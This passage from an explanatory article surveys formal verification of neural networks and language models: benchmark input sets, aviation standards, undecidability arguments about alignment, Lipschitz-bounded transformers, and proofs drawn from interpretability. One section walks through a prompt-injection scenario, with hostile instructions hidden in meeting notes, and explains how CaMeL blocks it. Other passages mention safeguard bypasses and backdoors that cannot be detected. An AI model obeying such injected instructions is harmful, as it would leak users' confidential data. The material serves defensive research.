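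Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks that the classifier recognises all of them. The guarantee covers only the digits the generator can draw, which may differ from the ones people write. The text benchmark safeNLP has a similar weakness. It represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, rewrites the sentence in several ways, and draws the smallest box around the results. The verifier then proves that a classifier treats every point in the box alike. The box may include points that correspond to no sentence and may exclude paraphrases that nobody thought of.

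Verification tools cannot detect such mistakes, because they take the property as given. Engineers have to justify the input set separately, using measurements of how the sensors behave and where the system will operate. They can also monitor inputs in service and treat any outside the verified set as having no guarantee.

### What safety authorities ask for

The 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues fits both kinds of proof into a conventional development process. It places a priori properties in early design, because engineers must know the constraint when they choose an architecture, and a posteriori properties in detailed design, when there are trained weights to verify. Implementation comes after both, so quantization and the target hardware can still invalidate either kind of proof.

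Some relevant rules are already in force, although they were not written with learned models in mind. Aviation regulators accept DO-178C as a standard for aircraft software, and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows proofs to replace some tests. Applicants must justify their claim that their method is sound. If they use a tool's output without checking it by other means, they must also show that the tool is trustworthy, which is one practical reason to want a small proof checker.

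ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its use is voluntary, and it does not specify how robust a particular product must be.

Also in 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace jointly published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. The properties included stability under small changes in the readings, and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear never lengthen the predicted life. The report shows how formal proofs could support an application for approval, but it creates no obligations.

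EASA's own guidance began as a non-binding concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. In it, EASA asks developers to verify a model's stability and robustness, and to show that converting or optimizing the trained model has not damaged the properties they established earlier, as quantization can. In November 2025, EASA published more formal draft specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI for public consultation, as NPA 2025-07. The proposal takes effect only if EASA adopts a final version.

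SAE in the United States and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a companion standard for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025 and may have changed during 2026, so an applicant should check its status before relying on it. Even a published industry standard becomes a route to approval only when a regulator accepts it.

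## Can either route reach large language models?

A large language model is a network, usually a transformer, trained to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The leading models have billions of weights, and the properties people most want from them, such as never helping someone to cause harm, are much harder to write down than a limit on braking distance. Some researchers also argue that only guarantees by design can work, because checking a finished model is impossible in principle.

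### The argument from Rice's theorem

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, call an AI system aligned if a program J, the judge, accepts its output for every input. They ask whether a verifier V could read any program at all and decide whether it is aligned, and they argue that it could not:

1. Suppose that V exists and is always right.
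2. Write a program M that contains a copy of V and can read its own code.
3. M runs V on itself. If V answers "aligned", M produces an output that J rejects. If V answers "misaligned", M produces only outputs that J accepts.
4. V is wrong about M in both cases, so V cannot exist.

This is an instance of Rice's theorem, by which the same is true of every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through the architecture instead of trying to verify arbitrary models.

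The proof is valid, but it only rules out a verifier that works on every program. A verifier may still succeed on a narrower class, as with ReLU networks. A language model with fixed weights and limits on input and output length is a finite object. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that if the input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2^L inputs. M is not a counterexample to this verifier, because M would have to run the whole search within its own fixed amount of computation.

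They reply that every verifier then needs a larger computer than the system it checks, and that checking the larger computer needs one larger still. But engineers can check a verifier by reasoning about its code instead of by exhaustive search, as Tobler and colleagues did for their robustness certifier.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Verifiers avoid trying inputs one by one, but the best tool still often fails on even the tiny vision transformers in the verification competition.

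Melo and colleagues also propose that AI systems should always halt, which they say would make alignment decidable. But halting alone is not enough. For any program P, let A be a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs "harmful" if P has finished by then and "harmless" otherwise. A always halts, but it outputs "harmful" for some n exactly when P eventually finishes, and no algorithm can decide for every P whether it finishes. For alignment to be decidable, the input must also have a maximum length, as it does in language models.

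Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a different objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. An algorithm can check one fixed finite system, though this can be as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But no algorithm can do this for a claim about all finite systems at once, or decide in general whether a self-modifying system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

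That inference holds if the system may change in any way. A designer could instead allow only updates that come with a checked proof of safety. The property would then hold after every update, but the system would have to reject safe updates that it couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita considers this loss of generality unavoidable in such schemes. Many engineers would probably accept it for a safety-critical system.

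### A filter that needs a definition

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter architecture. It is the run-time checker described earlier, with J as the rule, and it replaces any output that J rejects with a fixed, acceptable reply.

Melo and colleagues' approach doesn't supply a usable definition of alignment, because it takes J as given. They acknowledge that defining J is the main difficulty. Their worked example is a classifier whose confidence must lie between 0 and 1, and clipping the number is enough to ensure that. Nobody has a comparable formula for harmful advice. Some developers train a second model to act as J, but this guarantees only that the output passed the second model's check.

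Judging outputs one at a time is also too weak for an agent, a language model that works in a loop and uses tools. Reading a confidential file and emailing a stranger may each be acceptable, but doing the first and then the second is not. Melo and colleagues recognise that loops can break the guarantee and suggest limiting the number of steps. A limit ensures that the agent stops, but the agent could still read the file and send the email in two steps.

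Like any run-time checker, the filter can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate, so its value depends on which of those rules are worth enforcing.

### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound is at least easy to define. Ordinary attention has none, but in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture so that a bound exists. They scaled down the dot products in attention, removed layer normalization and limited the size of the vectors that represent tokens. After each training step, they brought the norm of every weight matrix back under a chosen limit.

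The models have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of tokens in unseen text that the model predicts correctly. In the bounds, the size of a change is its root mean square at the token that changes most.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
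| LipsFormer | none | 10^130 | 30.1 | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5 | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5 | 160 |

The last model matched the ordinary one after training on four times as much text, but its bound is useless as a guarantee because it allows the output to change by more than the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

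The bound is so large because the factors multiply from layer to layer. With a limit of 16, the two matrices in a feed-forward block can together magnify a change by 16 × 16/1.13, or about 227. The division by 1.13 comes from a rescaled activation function. The bound for attention also rises with the size of its inputs, which may grow with depth. The true constant is probably far smaller, since no activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens exceeded 160, but nobody has proved a useful bound for this model.

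Small bounds are possible on easier tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of tokens in Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a larger published model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the larger model may have been poorly tuned.

Even a good bound on how much the output can change would be an odd safety property for a language model, because some small edits should change the output sharply. Adding "not" to a question, for example, can reverse the correct answer. The bound is also defined by distances between the vectors that represent tokens, but users change words, and two words with opposite meanings may have similar vectors. For now, limiting the weights seems more useful for training. The models with limited weights trained stably without layer normalization, whereas the same architecture without those limits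 failed to train.

### Rules about form and the flow of data

Developers can guarantee the form of a model's text much more easily. In grammar-constrained generation, a program works out which tokens could come next in a valid text and sets the probability of all others to zero before the model draws its next token. The text then follows the grammar whatever the weights are, as long as the model reaches the end before it hits its length limit.

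Suppose a grammar requires a medical assistant to fill in a field called "dose in milligrams" with a number from 0 to 50. The assistant can never write 500 or leave the field blank, but it can still write 50 when the correct dose is 5. A grammar can also cause errors. If it permits only "yes" and "no", a model that would otherwise have answered "I don't know" has to pick one.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, protects agents against prompt injection by enforcing rules about where data may go. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program, the interpreter.

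Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a confidential report to the address in some meeting notes, but an attacker has added a different address to the notes, along with an instruction to send the payroll file as well. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan to find the address in the notes, fetch the report and send it. The second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and returns an address. The interpreter carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends anything, it checks a policy, such as a rule that confidential files may go only to colleagues.

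The attacker can change the address the second model returns. But the notes cannot add a step to the plan, so the payroll file stays where it is, and the interpreter blocks the report from being sent outside the company. Both facts hold for every output the second model could give, so nobody has to verify its weights. Compliance depends on the interpreter, which is ordinary software and much smaller than the model.

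CaMeL stopped nearly all such attacks in tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that includes them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes task performance with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it. The design suits tasks that the first model can plan from the request alone. It doesn't suit a request like "Do whatever this email asks", because the plan would have to come from untrusted text.

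The policy also doesn't check whether data is accurate, so if the attacker changes the time of a meeting in the notes, the assistant may put the wrong time in the user's calendar without breaking any rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter runs plans written in a subset of Python, whose exceptions and flexible types make it hard to prove strong claims about the flow of information. For example, if a plan crashes only when a secret number is odd, anyone who sees the crash learns that the number is odd. A language built for tracking the flow of information could let a checker reject such a plan before it runs.

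### Proofs from an explanation of the weights

The a posteriori route needs a way to shorten proofs about transformers. One candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from the weights what algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned such explanations into proofs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number with the most attention. They set out to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

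One proof is to run the network on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose the input is (10, 20, 63, 40). If the network outputs 63 on every arrangement of 63, 40 and 10 that ends in 40, and on every such arrangement of 63, 40 and 20, then it must output 63 on the original input. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

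Even shorter proofs use the explanation. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so a proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for each one's contribution.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2 |
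| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five points. Unlike a generalization bound, it doesn't depend on a random sample.

The last two rows differ because the cruder proof separately bounds two terms that depend on the same number, the same problem that made interval arithmetic do badly on f. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving most of the shared dependence into one of the terms before bounding them.

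For a vocabulary of 50,000 and an input of 1,000 tokens, the second method would take on the order of 10^20 operations, fewer than training a large language model takes. But the shortcut about three different numbers holds for a single attention layer, whereas language models have many, with feed-forward blocks between them.

Errors also accumulate. When Gross and colleagues replaced each of three matrices with its simplest part and assumed the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. The gap could be far larger in a deep model, because the worst cases multiply from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead, which might give good predictions but would not be a proof.

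*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations, because a more faithful account of a network should yield a tighter bound or a shorter proof. For now, that seems a more realistic use than proving how accurate a language model is. Such a proof would also need an exact description of the texts the model will receive and a formula for scoring its answers, both of which were available for the task of finding the largest number.

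### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Each system would have a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability of failure.

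Some researchers argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Cryptographic techniques can also make some planted flaws practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, which is their answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. In their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for errors in the model, but it can be weak. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 99% after ten steps and only 37% after a thousand. Justifying the value of ε also takes evidence from outside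 the proof.

Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's predictions could be encoded in billions of weights, and a proof needs a model that people can inspect. An AI can also do serious damage by accident, without predicting much.

They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. This is their best reply and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the proof adds much when the main doubt is about the assumptions.

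People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of them. A wider range is more likely to cover what the person actually does, but it makes safety harder to prove. For example, almost no medical advice is provably harmless if the range includes doing the opposite of whatever the assistant advises.

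Specifications raise similar problems. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, one has to define harm and predict the advice's effects. One could require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier has to find the chatbot's beliefs in its weights. A measurable substitute for harm may work well in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimizes against it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but reply that other approaches to safety face them too, and they expect AI to help people write and criticise specifications.

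Their argument is stronger for narrow tasks. One of their examples is a language model that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The verifier checks each translation rather than the model that wrote it, so the size of the network doesn't matter. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle in practice, because the system can discard any translation it cannot verify and generate another. This approach works only where the output can be checked before it is used, as a program or a design can, and where "correct" has a definition.

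### Does it help that AI can now write the proofs?

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proofs take a great deal of skilled labour, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI can now do so. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. By November, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 1,000 agents running a newer model could convert an existing proof of the theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

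Fermat's Last Theorem was a more favourable case than language models are. Its statement fits on one line, and the agents followed a proof that mathematicians had already published. Nobody has a precise statement of "this model never gives harmful advice". For many models the claim is also false, and therefore impossible to prove, since users keep finding ways around their safeguards. Even a true and precise claim about a large network may have no short proof if the network's weights do not follow any pattern simple enough to reason about.

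Most of the related work from 2026 concerns ordinary software. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a proof that one stage of a compiler is correct. Researchers guided it and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the formal proof themselves. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents a system that sets proof tasks about real programs and labels every claim with a checked proof or refutation. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to model what agents do, and notes that earlier successes came from fields with precise specifications, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on runs of a black-box model.

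AI has helped somewhat with verifying trained networks. It wrote Vibecheck, a verifier that succeeded in the 2026 competition, but it did not write the proofs. *Spec2Weights* (November 2026) deals with certifying networks that a language model writes directly from a specification. Such a network starts with a precise statement of what it should do, which a network trained on internet text lacks.

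For large language models, AI-written proofs may be most useful for the software around the model. AI can now help verify programs like CaMeL's interpreter, a checker for translated code, or a program that enforces a grammar. A proof about any of them would still hold if the developer replaced the language model, as long as the surrounding code and its rules stayed the same.
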